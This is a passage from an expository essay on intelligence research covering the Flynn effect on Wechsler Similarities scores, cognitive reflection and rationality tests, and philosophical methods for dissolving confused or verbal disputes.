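| Information | Answers general knowledge questions | 2.2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

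Overall IQ rose by 17.6 points. (Flynn's printed figure for Similarities in the first period works out at 11.4, but his totals add up only if it is 13.9.)

The gap between Similarities and Vocabulary is the most surprising, because people who do well on one usually do well on the other. Among the Scottish adults described earlier, the two subtests had g loadings of 0.80 and 0.83. If a rise in g had caused the whole gain of 1.6 standard deviations on Similarities, g would have had to rise by 1.6 / 0.80 = 2 standard deviations. Vocabulary should then have risen by 2 × 0.83 = 1.66 standard deviations, or about 25 points, but it rose by only 4 points. American children's loadings will differ a little from these, but not by enough to explain the difference.

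Other parts of the table fit less well with a special gain in classification. Coding, which has very little to do with concepts, rose by 18 points. Similarities gained its lead before 1972. From then until 2002 it rose by 10 points, about the same as Block Design. The clearest division in the table is between the tests of word meanings, facts and sums, which schools teach directly and which hardly changed, and nearly all the other tests, which rose much more.

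Flynn attributes this division to children having to solve Similarities questions without a method they have already learned. He cites an analysis of 23 tests in which Similarities and matrix puzzles were the best measures of fluid reasoning by a wide margin, and he notes that matrix scores have risen about as fast in many countries. If he is right, much of what rose was fluid reasoning, which psychologists already recognise as a broad ability, and there is less need to propose a separate ability to classify.

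The small gain on Vocabulary was also found only in children. Flynn compared adults' and children's gains on the Wechsler subtests and found that adults' gains exceeded children's by the most on Vocabulary.

### Why more children say "mammals"

On the Similarities subtest, examiners give two points for a general category, one for a shared property or function, and none for an answer that states no similarity. A child asked how a pound and a yard are alike gets two points for "both measures" and one for "you can measure things with them". On an old question about liberty and justice, examiners gave two points for "both are ideals", one for "both are freedoms", and none for saying that both are what we have in America.

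Flynn invents the example of being asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common. "Both are mammals" would get full marks, and "both have four legs" would presumably get one point. He thinks an American in 1900 would probably have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which would get no points. Someone who knew that both were mammals might still have found it too trivial to mention, because people cared about what they could do with animals.

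According to Flynn, people learned to sort the world into abstract categories as scientific ways of thinking spread, largely through schools. American adults in 1900 averaged about seven years of schooling, and a quarter had four years or less. The number of managerial, professional and technical jobs has grown since then, and Flynn points out that people in these jobs often must make decisions without set rules.

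Flynn also estimates how much the scoring rules alone could matter. If Similarities scores had always risen at their later rate, children in 1900 would have had an average IQ of about 50 by today's standards, too low for most of them to follow a baseball game. A child who never named a category could get at most half marks on most questions, for a maximum total of 22. Flynn supposes that the average child in 1900 would have scored about 11, which corresponds to an IQ of 70. A preference for practical answers would then explain 30 of the 50 missing points, and Flynn thinks real improvement in solving new problems may explain much of the rest. But he gives no evidence for the score of 11, so the preference for practical answers could explain a quite different share.

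Flynn illustrates the older way of thinking with interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted with peasants in Central Asia in the early 1930s. One man was told that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. Asked what colour the bears there are, he replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen, though he might believe an old man who had been there. In another interview, a peasant was told that Germany has no camels and that a certain city is in Germany. He guessed that a large city should have camels. When pressed, he suggested that the city might be too small to have room for them.

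Flynn doesn't think these people lacked logic. They could easily have reasoned that if basset hounds are good for hunting and this dog is a basset hound, then this dog is good for hunting. He even says the peasants were right, because logic alone can't establish what colour bears are. They answered a question about real bears, while the interviewer wanted to know what followed from the premises.

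The interviews are limited evidence. Flynn paraphrases them from a 1979 book by Hallpike, who had picked out striking examples from Luria's interviews, and both exchanges are about deduction, not about how two things are alike. The interviews also make it harder to see the rise as progress in conceptual reasoning. The difficult step in the earlier argument about blame was deciding whether to believe a premise. The man who wouldn't talk about bears he hadn't seen was being careful about that step, and a child who has learned to accept premises for the sake of argument may be no better at judging them.

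It is also unclear whether children improved at formal thinking in general. Flynn cites a French study in which the share of 14-year-olds who could reason formally, by the standards of the psychologist Jean Piaget, rose from 35 per cent in 1967 to 55 per cent in 1996. But he also cites British research in which schoolchildren's scores on Piaget's tasks about volume and heaviness fell by 0.8 standard deviations between 1975 and 2003.

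### How averages can move while correlations stay the same

Average scores on Similarities and Vocabulary diverged widely over time, yet people who do well on one still tend to do well on the other. This is possible because adding ten points to everybody's score on one test changes no correlation. Flynn illustrates this with the decathlon. Good athletes tend to do well in all ten events, so a factor analysis would find a general athletic factor. If young people became obsessed with sprinting, performance thirty years later might have risen by a full standard deviation in the 100 metres, by half of one in the hurdles, and not at all in the high jump. The best athletes would still beat the others in every event, so a new factor analysis would find the same general factor.

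For the same reason, the Flynn effect can't show that classification is a distinct factor. It can only show that some scores changed more than others, which happens with nearly all training.

The gain also spread only partly to other kinds of problem, which makes it weaker evidence of a separate ability. Matrix scores rose along with Similarities scores, but Arithmetic scores barely moved, even though matrices and arithmetic both involve abstract problems. American schools have taught young children matrix-type problems since 1991 in the hope of improving their mathematics. Between 1973 and 2000, younger pupils gained almost 7 points on national mathematics tests, but pupils in their last year of school did not improve.

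### Measurement invariance across generations

A higher score means a higher ability only if the test works in the same way for both generations. Psychologists call this measurement invariance: two people with the same underlying ability should get the same score on average, whenever they were born. A simple model of a subtest is:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

If the intercept rises between generations, everyone's score goes up without any change in the ability. For example, two equally able children, one tested in 1947 and the other in 2002, might both notice that dogs and rabbits have four legs and are mammals. The first child mentions the legs and gets one point, while the second says "mammals", because teachers like that kind of answer, and gets two.

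Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked for such shifts in five tests. They analysed new data on Dutch adults' Wechsler scores from 1967 to 1999, a Dutch aptitude test from 1984 to 1995 and a Dutch children's test from 1982 to 1993, and reanalysed results from two earlier studies. They concluded that invariance across generations was "untenable". Some subtests had a uniform bias, meaning that one generation scored higher than equally able members of another by the same amount at every ability level.

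This is a serious problem for the view that people's intelligence rose as much as their scores. It is less serious for Flynn, who also denies that a single common ability lifted all the scores. He objects to dismissing a gain as an artefact merely because it does not follow the factor loadings, and argues that familiarity with tests cannot explain much of it. Repeated testing adds a few points and then quickly stops helping, whereas American scores had been rising steadily since at least 1932, before testing was common.

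This result doesn't settle whether conceptual reasoning is a separate ability. An intercept can rise because people have a new habit of answering or because they have improved at a skill that only that subtest measures. To tell these apart, researchers would need several classification tests from each generation, but the earlier Wechsler editions included only one, Similarities. The new data were all Dutch, so they also don't show how much of the American gain on Similarities was bias.

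### Gains and g loadings

If g itself had risen, scores should have risen most on the subtests with the highest g loadings. Researchers can check this by correlating each subtest's loading with its gain. *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*, by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, reports small to modest negative correlations in two Dutch test batteries. Their later meta-analysis, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), used 11 data points from five papers, covering 16,663 people, and estimated the true correlation at −0.38. So the gains tended to be somewhat larger on subtests with lower loadings.

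This supports Flynn's claim that the rise was not a rise in g, but it doesn't identify what did rise. Similarities fits this pattern poorly, because it has a high loading and also the largest gain. Correlations based on so few subtests are also unstable. Pairing the four Scottish loadings given earlier with the American gains on the same subtests gives a correlation of −0.29, but leaving out Vocabulary changes it to +0.70. The meta-analysis included only studies with at least seven subtests, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

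### Recent declines

More recently, scores in several countries have fallen. *The negative Flynn Effect* (Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn, 2016) identified nine studies that reported declines, from seven countries. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) analysed the scores of 394,378 US adults who took a free online personality survey that included ability questions. Between 2006 and 2018, scores fell on matrix puzzles, number and letter series, and verbal reasoning, which covered logic and vocabulary. Scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes generally rose from 2011 to 2018. The steepest changes were among people aged 18 to 22 and people with less education, according to the paper's highlights in Marginal Revolution's *Uh-oh, reverse Flynn effect edition* (2023).

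The participants were volunteers, and the kind of person who takes an online personality test may have changed over the 13 years. Northwestern University also cautioned in its announcement, *Americans’ IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), that lower scores do not mean lower mental ability. The direction also varies by country. In German-speaking samples, matrix scores stagnated between 2001 and 2011 but had risen again by 2024.

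The American survey and the German-language matrix tests include no questions about how two things are alike, so they can't show whether classification has declined. But scores that rise together in one period can move in opposite directions in another, as matrix and spatial scores did in the American survey after both had risen during the twentieth century. If these groupings change from decade to decade, a gap that opened between Similarities and Vocabulary scores in one period is weak evidence of a permanent division between abilities.

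### A habit or an ability

Similarities scores rose too fast for genetic change to explain, so the cause must lie in how people lived and what they learned. A child may answer "mammals" because school has taught her to prefer such answers, which is a thinking disposition, or because she can now find categories she would once have missed, which is an ability. She gets two points either way, so the scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from each.

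Researchers could try to separate habit from ability by telling people with little schooling that the examiner wants the name of a category. If this closed most of the gap in scores with people who had more schooling, the gap would mostly reflect habit.

Even a real ability to classify would not amount to conceptual reasoning. In the question about liberty and justice, a child gets full marks for calling both ideals, without having to defend the answer. A philosopher would ask whether justice is an ideal or something people can demand as a right, but the scoring guide accepts either answer. Flynn lists critical acumen and wisdom separately from solving problems on the spot, and the Wechsler gains do not show whether people improved at either of the first two.

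## Cognitive reflection and rationality tests

We cannot tell from the rise in Similarities scores whether children had learned to find categories or only to prefer them as answers. Psychologists who study rationality have tried to measure this kind of difference directly, using problems that most educated adults could solve but often get wrong because a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. If IQ does not fully explain who avoids these errors, intelligence tests may miss an important part of reasoning.

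### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The right answer is five minutes, but many people are tempted to say 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people have to say when it covered half the lake. The right answer is day 47, and the tempting one is day 24.

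Frederick had good evidence that the wrong answer usually comes first. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often written 10 cents and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents and written 10. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They estimated that 92 per cent of people would solve it, while those who had solved it estimated 62 per cent. People did much better on a similar problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same and the numbers are more awkward, but no answer comes to mind immediately, so people work it out.

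Between 2003 and 2005, 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, took the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). A third got every question wrong and 17 per cent got all three right. The average score was 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 0.57 at the University of Toledo, so scores are clearly related to academic ability. Frederick described what the test measures as an "ability or disposition" to resist the first answer that comes to mind. The distinction between ability and disposition matters a great deal in deciding whether reasoning includes a separate ability.

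### Reflection, intelligence and arithmetic

Among the 921 people who also took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general ability, CRT scores correlated 0.43 with Wonderlic scores. The CRT has only three questions, so measurement error lowers this correlation and makes the two tests look more distinct than they are. *Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2021) collected studies in which the three-question test had reliabilities between 0.57 and 0.71. Correcting for measurement error with the middle value, 0.64, gives a correlation of 0.43 / √0.64 = 0.54, which raises the variance that the two tests share from 18 to 29 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because the Wonderlic also has measurement error and many of the students came from selective universities.

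Even so, a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the differences in CRT scores unexplained. Skill with numbers may explain part of the rest. Frederick found that the CRT correlated 0.46 with the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and only 0.24 with the verbal section.

*Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2022) combined results from many studies, with up to 20,307 people in a single analysis. Intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69 per cent of the differences in cognitive reflection. The researchers also looked for a separate reflection factor and found none. The remaining 31 per cent could still include something important, but these results provide no evidence that it is a single ability.

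The results were similar for verbal versions of the test, which need no calculation. A typical verbal question is "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?" The answer is second, not first. It is not obvious why numerical ability should help with this. Perhaps people who are good with numbers are more used to checking their answers. If so, statistically removing numerical ability would also remove some of the reflection that the test is supposed to measure.

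There is also some doubt about whether high scorers are reflecting. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the right answer to reasoning problems intuitively. Some people may have done so many problems like this that the right method has become automatic, so they would get full marks without ever being tempted by 10 cents or having to reflect.

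### Stanovich's distinction between intelligence and rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued for many years that intelligence and rationality are different. An intelligence test shows what people can do when someone gives them a clear problem and tells them to try their best. In ordinary life, people also have to notice that a problem needs effort, and make that effort without being told to. At work, too, what people can do can be a poor guide to what they usually do. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found very low correlations between how fast supermarket cashiers could process items and how fast they usually did.

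On Stanovich's account, people reason badly mainly because they are "cognitive misers" who settle for the first plausible answer, or because they lack the necessary knowledge, which he and others call mindware. For example, someone who has never learned to multiply the chances of two independent events will struggle to work out how likely both are to happen, however carefully they think. Rationality in this sense includes knowledge and willingness to think carefully, as well as ability. So even if Stanovich is right that intelligence tests miss a lot of rationality, the part they miss might not be an ability.

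The first evidence for his view is the modest correlation between intelligence and various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, which the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Some well-known biases seem almost unrelated to intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. For instance, half the participants might read that a treatment saves 200 of 600 patients, and the other half that 400 of the 600 die. Participants can't see that the researcher is comparing the two descriptions, so intelligent people have no special reason to be on their guard.

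In 2016, Stanovich and his colleagues published a much larger test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART). Its 20 subtests cover skills that include probabilistic and statistical reasoning. The total score correlated at 0.695 with a short test of cognitive ability made up of antonyms, analogies and a word checklist. Ritchie (2017), reviewing the CART, thought this refuted the claim that it measured something very different from intelligence. He added that a fuller IQ test would probably have explained more than the 48 per cent of the variance that the short test explained.

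It may seem odd that single tasks correlate only 0.20 to 0.35 with intelligence while the total correlates almost 0.70, but both can be true. When researchers add up many subtests, the quirks of each tend to cancel out, and whatever the subtests share accumulates. Suppose each of 20 equally weighted subtests correlates 0.35 with IQ and 0.20 with every other subtest. The total will then correlate with IQ at

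(20 × 0.35) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.20) = 0.71

In this made-up example, IQ explains only 12 per cent of the differences in scores on any one subtest. But once IQ is held constant, the average correlation between subtests falls from 0.20 to about 0.09. Each subtest measures a good deal that IQ tests miss, but the subtests have little in common apart from IQ. Stanovich could therefore be right that intelligent people often make particular errors, even if there is no general ability to be rational.

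### Predicting errors and performance at work

A stronger argument for separateness is the CRT's incremental validity. Stanovich's group gave the CRT to 346 people, mostly first-year students, along with 15 problems about common biases and five deductive arguments. One argument was that all living things need water, roses need water, and so roses are living things. Participants had to recognize that the conclusion, though true, doesn't follow from the premises.

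The group then tried to predict people's combined scores on the bias and argument tasks. Vocabulary and matrix puzzles accounted for 17.3 per cent of the variation in these scores. Three tests of executive function added 5.6 percentage points, and questionnaires about thinking dispositions added 2.1. The CRT, which has only three questions, added another 11.2 points even when it was entered last.

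These results show that the CRT is useful, but they are weaker evidence of a separate ability. The only arithmetic control was a test of repeatedly adding single digits, and several of the bias problems were about probability, so the CRT might have been measuring mathematical ability. Some of the gain may also come from the CRT compensating for measurement error in the two short intelligence tests.

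Another problem is that the CRT and the bias problems both contain many tempting wrong answers, so people who have learned to be suspicious of trick questions will do better on both. Stanovich's group thought the CRT was partly a sample of rational thinking, not just a measure of an underlying ability. If so, it may predict the other scores partly because it tests the same kind of thinking.

Predicting how people do at work, in training and in education avoids this problem. Otero and colleagues combined seven samples with 1,508 people and found that cognitive reflection correlated 0.36 with job performance after correction for measurement error. Intelligence alone correlated 0.44, and adding reflection raised this to 0.465. In 15 samples with 3,705 people, adding reflection to intelligence raised the correlation with success in training and education from 0.620 to 0.622.

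They concluded from the small gain in predicting job performance that reflection and intelligence are related but different. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their later failure to find a reflection factor. The gain could come from numerical ability, which this analysis did not include. Some of the studies also used laboratory tasks instead of real jobs, and none used supervisors' ratings, one of the most common measures of job performance.

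Other tests of decision-making may measure something besides fluid intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues cite research by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff in which people who did badly on such a test reported more bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. These people might have lacked an ability, but they might also have been careless or never learned how to manage money.

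### Do rationality tests share a factor?

Burgoyne and colleagues looked for a distinct rationality factor in 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college. Each person took ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention, and four tests of rationality.

One of the rationality tests was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. The participant sees four cards, showing A, D, 4 and 7, and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule to check is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Participants had to choose the two cards that would show whether this was true:

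- The A is worth turning over, because an odd number on the back would break the rule.
- The D is irrelevant, because the rule is only about cards with an A.
- The 4 is tempting but useless. If there is an A on the back, the card fits the rule, and if there is another letter, the rule doesn't apply.
- The 7 is the card most people miss. If it has an A on the back, the rule is false.

The average score was 0.74 out of 10. Someone choosing two cards at random would be right one time in six, for an average of about 1.7, so most people were not just guessing. They were drawn to the 4, much as people are drawn to 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

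Another test measured the conjunction fallacy. In its most famous question, people read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist activist, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The other two tests were about base rates, meaning how common something is in a population. In one, people read that a group contains 996 women and 4 men, and that a person picked from it at random has stereotypically male interests. That person is still almost certainly a woman. In the other, people estimated probabilities from medical and similar evidence. Suppose 1 per cent of people have skin cancer, and a test detects 99.5 per cent of cases but gives a false alarm for 0.5 per cent of healthy people. Among 10,000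 people, about 99.5 of the 100 with cancer will test positive, along with 49.5 of the 9,900 without it. The chance that someone who tests positive has cancer is therefore 99.5 / 149, or 67 per cent, not 99.5 per cent.

People who did better on the other tests did worse on this last one. The scoring may partly explain this, because someone who understood nothing and answered 50 per cent would be closer to 67 than someone who sensibly noticed the 99.5, though other ways of scoring gave similar results. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that this could be evidence against a general ability to be rational. They left the test out of their main analysis because it would have made a rationality factor hard to interpret, but this also makes the factor look more coherent than the original set of tests was.

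The three remaining tests shared a factor that correlated 0.54 with general intelligence (g). A model in which the two were identical fitted the data significantly worse. The researchers had already allowed for measurement error, so it can't explain why the correlation was so far below 1. They then fitted a model in which each rationality test could load on both g and a separate rationality factor.

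| Test | Loading on g | Loading on rationality factor |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Base rates with stereotypes | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Wason task | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The conjunction and stereotype tests correlated at 0.49. Their loadings on g predict a correlation of only 0.14 (0.45 × 0.31), and the rationality factor accounts for the remaining 0.35 (0.73 × 0.48). This correlation beyond what g predicts is the best psychometric evidence for Stanovich's view. Psychologists counted visual processing as a separate ability because of the same pattern.

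But the factor mostly reflects two very similar tests. Both describe a person who fits a stereotype and ask which of two statements is more likely. Anyone who has learned to ignore the description will do well on both. The Wason task looks quite different, and its correlation with the conjunction test (0.29) was also higher than the 0.09 predicted from g. However, nearly everyone scored zero or one on the Wason task, and five people had unusually high scores. When the researchers left those five out, the correlations between the rationality and ability tests became weaker.

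However, Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that a study by Timothy Bates found that rationality was very closely tied to general intelligence, and that irrationality might be just another measure of low intelligence. Shared genetic influences alone wouldn't prove this, since the same genes could affect two abilities. But together with the high correlation for the CART and the absence of a reflection factor, the study makes a large, general rational ability seem unlikely.

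### Ability or disposition

Even if part of rationality is separate from intelligence, it might be a habit rather than an ability. The bat-and-ball problem seems to support this, because almost everyone who avoids the obvious wrong answer, 10 cents, gets the right one. The arithmetic is easy for them once they look past that answer. But people who notice that 10 cents is wrong may also be better at arithmetic, so a better test would be to tell everyone that it is wrong.

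Questionnaires about thinking habits have explained little. The best-known one measures actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and to change one's mind. People rate how much they agree, for example, that some beliefs are too important to give up, however good the case against them. In Stanovich's student sample, this questionnaire and two others added only 2.1 percentage points to the prediction. In a 2008 study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, thinking dispositions explained 3 per cent of the variance in rationality after accounting for SAT scores.

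Stanovich's group would say that questionnaires are a poor way to measure habits, and this is plausible. Most people know they are supposed to be open-minded, and a person who never looks for counterevidence may not realise it. The CRT measures what people actually do, but it also measures arithmetic and intelligence, so we can't infer from its success how much of the difference between people is habit.

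Jackson and colleagues, whose research Burgoyne and colleagues describe, gave a more precise account of the habit. They measured how quickly people became confident in an answer and how confident they had to be before acting on it. People did better on reasoning tests if they had higher fluid intelligence, became confident less easily and demanded more confidence before deciding. Together, these three factors fully accounted for the correlations between the reasoning tests. If this result holds up, intelligence and two kinds of caution are enough to explain why the tests correlate, without a separate reasoning ability.

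Attention may also explain part of the habit. In the Atlanta study, rationality correlated 0.49 with attention control, which includes the ability to stop an automatic response. In one attention test, people had to look away from a flashing asterisk to identify a letter on the other side of the screen. Differences in attention control explained the link between working memory and rationality, but only part of the link between fluid intelligence and rationality. Someone who answers 10 cents may therefore have trouble suppressing that answer, not just be unwilling to question it.

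My-side thinking is where a disposition seems most likely to matter for philosophy.

### One-sided arguments and missing answer keys

Myside bias is the tendency to judge claims and arguments in a way that favours one's own opinions. A person who supports the death penalty, for example, might quickly find the flaw in an argument against it and miss the same flaw in an argument for it. Avoiding this bias is closer to conceptual reasoning than solving the bat-and-ball problem is, because people often have a favourite conclusion when they judge an argument about blame or free will. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Stanovich and West as showing that myside bias, unlike many other measures of rationality, does not correlate with cognitive ability.

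If that is right, intelligent people are no fairer than others to arguments they dislike. But measurement error could explain some of the apparent independence between intelligence and the bias. Suppose researchers measure the bias by subtracting people's ratings of opposing arguments from their ratings of arguments for their own side. If each set of ratings has a reliability of 0.80, and the two correlate 0.60 because some people are generous to every argument, the difference has a reliability of (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. With an IQ test whose reliability is 0.90, a true correlation of 0.30 would then show up as 0.20. This much error would make a weak relationship hard to detect, but it wouldn't hide a strong one.

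Even if fairness is unrelated to intelligence, it would count as an ability only if the same people were fair about many different subjects, including ones they care about. And people might still differ in their willingness to be fair rather than their ability.

In 1997 research cited by Burgoyne and colleagues, Stanovich and West also found that actively open-minded thinking predicted how well students evaluated arguments about real-life situations, over and above their cognitive ability. This is especially relevant because judging arguments is the main part of conceptual reasoning. It suggests that willingness to consider both sides partly explains how well people judge arguments, which supports a separate disposition more than a separate ability.

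Most rationality tests are much further from philosophy, because nearly all their questions have correct answers. People trained in philosophy tend to do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but someone could answer every question on it correctly and still be bad at judging whether a strange counterexample refutes a moral principle. Someone who doesn't reflect might accept a bad premise too quickly. But even after reflecting, they can't calculate whether the premise is true the way they can calculate the answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

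The answer keys to these tests sometimes depend on conceptual arguments. Some critics say that people who give supposedly irrational answers are correctly answering a different question from the one the researcher intended. In the Linda problem, for instance, they may take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. Stanovich and West reply that if more intelligent people tend to give the official answer, the alternatives can't be equally good. Deciding between these positions takes conceptual reasoning, which the tests don't measure.

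Frederick asked people to choose between $500 for certain and a 15 per cent chance of $1,000,000. On average the gamble is worth $150,000, but a person who badly needs $500 might sensibly refuse it. Among people who failed every question on an eight-question version of the CRT, 25 per cent chose the gamble, compared with 82 per cent of those who answered all eight correctly. Frederick asks whether this makes the gamble the correct choice. The psychologist Robert Sternberg has objected to using high scorers as the standard, since they have "no monopoly on truth". If a test of conceptual reasoning also uses the answers that intelligent people prefer as its answer key, it will correlate with intelligence whether or not those answers are any good.

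## Dissolving confused questions, and insight problems as the nearest test

To dissolve a question is to show that it rests on a confusion, so that nothing remains to answer once people understand the confusion. For example, some people who get the Linda problem wrong may be taking "Linda is a bank teller" in a different sense from the researchers. If so, the two sides don't disagree about Linda, and they have nothing left to argue about once somebody points this out. Skill at dissolving questions could be a separate ability that psychologists have missed because ordinary tests never reward it. Every question on an IQ test has an answer, and someone who replied that a question was confused would get no marks.

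### The man and the squirrel

The best-known example comes from the American philosopher William James (1907), in *What Pragmatism Means*. On a camping trip, he returned from a walk to find his companions evenly split in an argument about an imaginary squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man on the far side runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but does he go round the squirrel?

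James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means passing from north of the squirrel to east, south and west of it, the man goes round. If it means being first in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. Everybody agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they had no fact left to find out.

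Most of the campers accepted this, but one or two called it an evasion and said they meant plain English "round". Such disagreement makes the skill harder to measure. A sum can be correct even if nobody accepts it, but it is less clear what makes a dissolution correct when some of the people who asked the question still want an answer.

James's rule was to ask what practical difference it would make if one side were right, and to call the dispute idle if it would make none. He took one example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Chemists had argued about whether certain compounds contained a hydrogen atom that moved about inside the molecule or were unstable mixtures of two substances. Ostwald thought the quarrel was unreal because no experiment could show which side was right. But chemists later separated the two forms of some of these compounds and measured how much of each a sample contained.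 People can be wrong to call a question empty, sometimes because nobody has yet thought of the right experiment.

### Pseudo-problems and category mistakes

The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to dismiss metaphysics, a whole branch of philosophy, in this way. In *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language* (1932), he claimed that its statements are, strictly speaking, meaningless. According to Citizendium's *The elimination of metaphysics*, he thought a statement could be meaningless in two ways. It could contain a meaningless word, such as "principle" in "water is the principle of the world", because nobody can say what observation would show that something was or wasn't the "principle". Or it could combine meaningful words wrongly, as in "Caesar is a prime number", because only numbers can be prime.

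The rules of grammar allow that sentence, though they forbid "Caesar is and", another of Carnap's examples that Vacura discusses in *Carnapova logická syntax jazyka a problém kategoriální chyby*. Carnap thought a logical language would do better, because people could tell whether any sentence in it was meaningful just by knowing what kind of sign each of its parts was. Dissolving a question would then be mostly a matter of following rules, which existing tests of deduction measure quite well. However, somebody would first have to translate the question into the logical language and decide what kind of thing each word stood for. Most of the difficulty lies in that step, and the rules don't help with it.

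In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used the term "category mistake" for the error of treating something as the wrong kind of thing. His example is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. The visitor assumes the university is another building, but it is the way the buildings and people he has already seen are organised. Ryle thought people made the same mistake when they imagined the mind as a hidden thing behind what a person does. Philosophers agree that the visitor is confused, but still disagree about whether Ryle was right about the mind.

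Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), traced many philosophical problems to words taken out of their usual setting. For example, clock time depends on where the sun is in the sky, and nobody has said what it would be on the sun itself. We may still think we understand "It is five o'clock on the sun" because we know what "It is five o'clock here" means. Wittgenstein thought philosophers should clear up such confusions instead of building theories, and this kind of work may be easier for language models.

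### Explaining why people ask the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, thinks it isn't enough to show that a question is confused. *Dissolving the Question* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes, because it makes the air vibrate, and another says no, because nobody hears anything. James would have been satisfied with distinguishing these two senses of "sound", but Yudkowsky also wants to know how the mind produces the feeling that something is still unanswered.

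Yudkowsky suggests imagining a network with a central unit for "sound", connected to outer units such as vibrations and hearing. The central unit is a useful shortcut because vibrations and hearing usually go together. In the empty forest, there are vibrations but no hearing. A person may know the state of every outer unit and still feel unsure whether the central unit should be on, and this uncertainty feels like a question about the forest. For free will, Yudkowsky leaves the explanation as homework for his readers. He rejects the answer that belief in free will helped our ancestors survive, because it gives a reason for the belief without describing the mental process that produces it.

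The network is only a metaphor, as Yudkowsky says, so it isn't evidence about how brains work. Also, an account of where a question comes from can explain a confusion, but we need some other reason to think that there is a confusion. A scientist could in principle trace how somebody's brain comes to produce the question of whether 91 is prime, and the question would still have an answer (it isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91).

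Yudkowsky calls finding these explanations "an entirely different art" from refuting a confusion. If he is right, dissolving a question takes at least two skills, one closer to philosophy and the other to psychology, and a person might have only one. He also warns that people can feel they have finished when they haven't, so researchers couldn't measure success by asking them whether a question still bothers them.

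### Chalmers's method

The philosopher David Chalmers has a more practical way to find out whether anything is left of a dispute. According to Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. To check this, they should:

1. Stop using the disputed word, along with any synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that they still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about. Roughly, this means that if they settled the new sentence, they would settle the old one too.
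3. Argue about the new sentence if they find one. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal.

Suppose Ann says that Pluto is a planet and Ben says it isn't. When they stop using the word "planet", they find they agree that Pluto is round, orbits the sun and shares its part of the solar system with many other icy bodies. They still disagree about how to use the word, because Ann thinks astronomers should respect tradition and Ben thinks they should classify things in whatever way is most useful to science. But they no longer have a dispute about Pluto itself.

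Suppose Ann thinks people could have free will even if physical law fixed everything they did, and Ben thinks they couldn't. They stop using the words "free will" and still disagree about whether anybody in such a world would deserve blame. Their dispute has survived so far, though it might not survive if they applied the method again to "blame". Another pair might agree that people in that world would deserve mild blame but wouldn't deserve punishment for its own sake. If they differed only about which of these "free will" requires, their dispute would be verbal, even though they used the same words as Ann and Ben. Chalmers concludes that whether a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on what the people arguing already agree about. A tester therefore can't just list sentences and ask which are confused.

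Chalmers's method requires people to think of the new sentence themselves, and he doesn't claim that it is mechanical. If they fail, they may not have looked hard enough. Sometimes, though, there are no other words left to use. Two people might agree on everything about an action except whether it is right. They could replace "right" with "ought", but if they gave up every moral word, they couldn't state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks such disputes can still be real, and calls them bedrock disputes.

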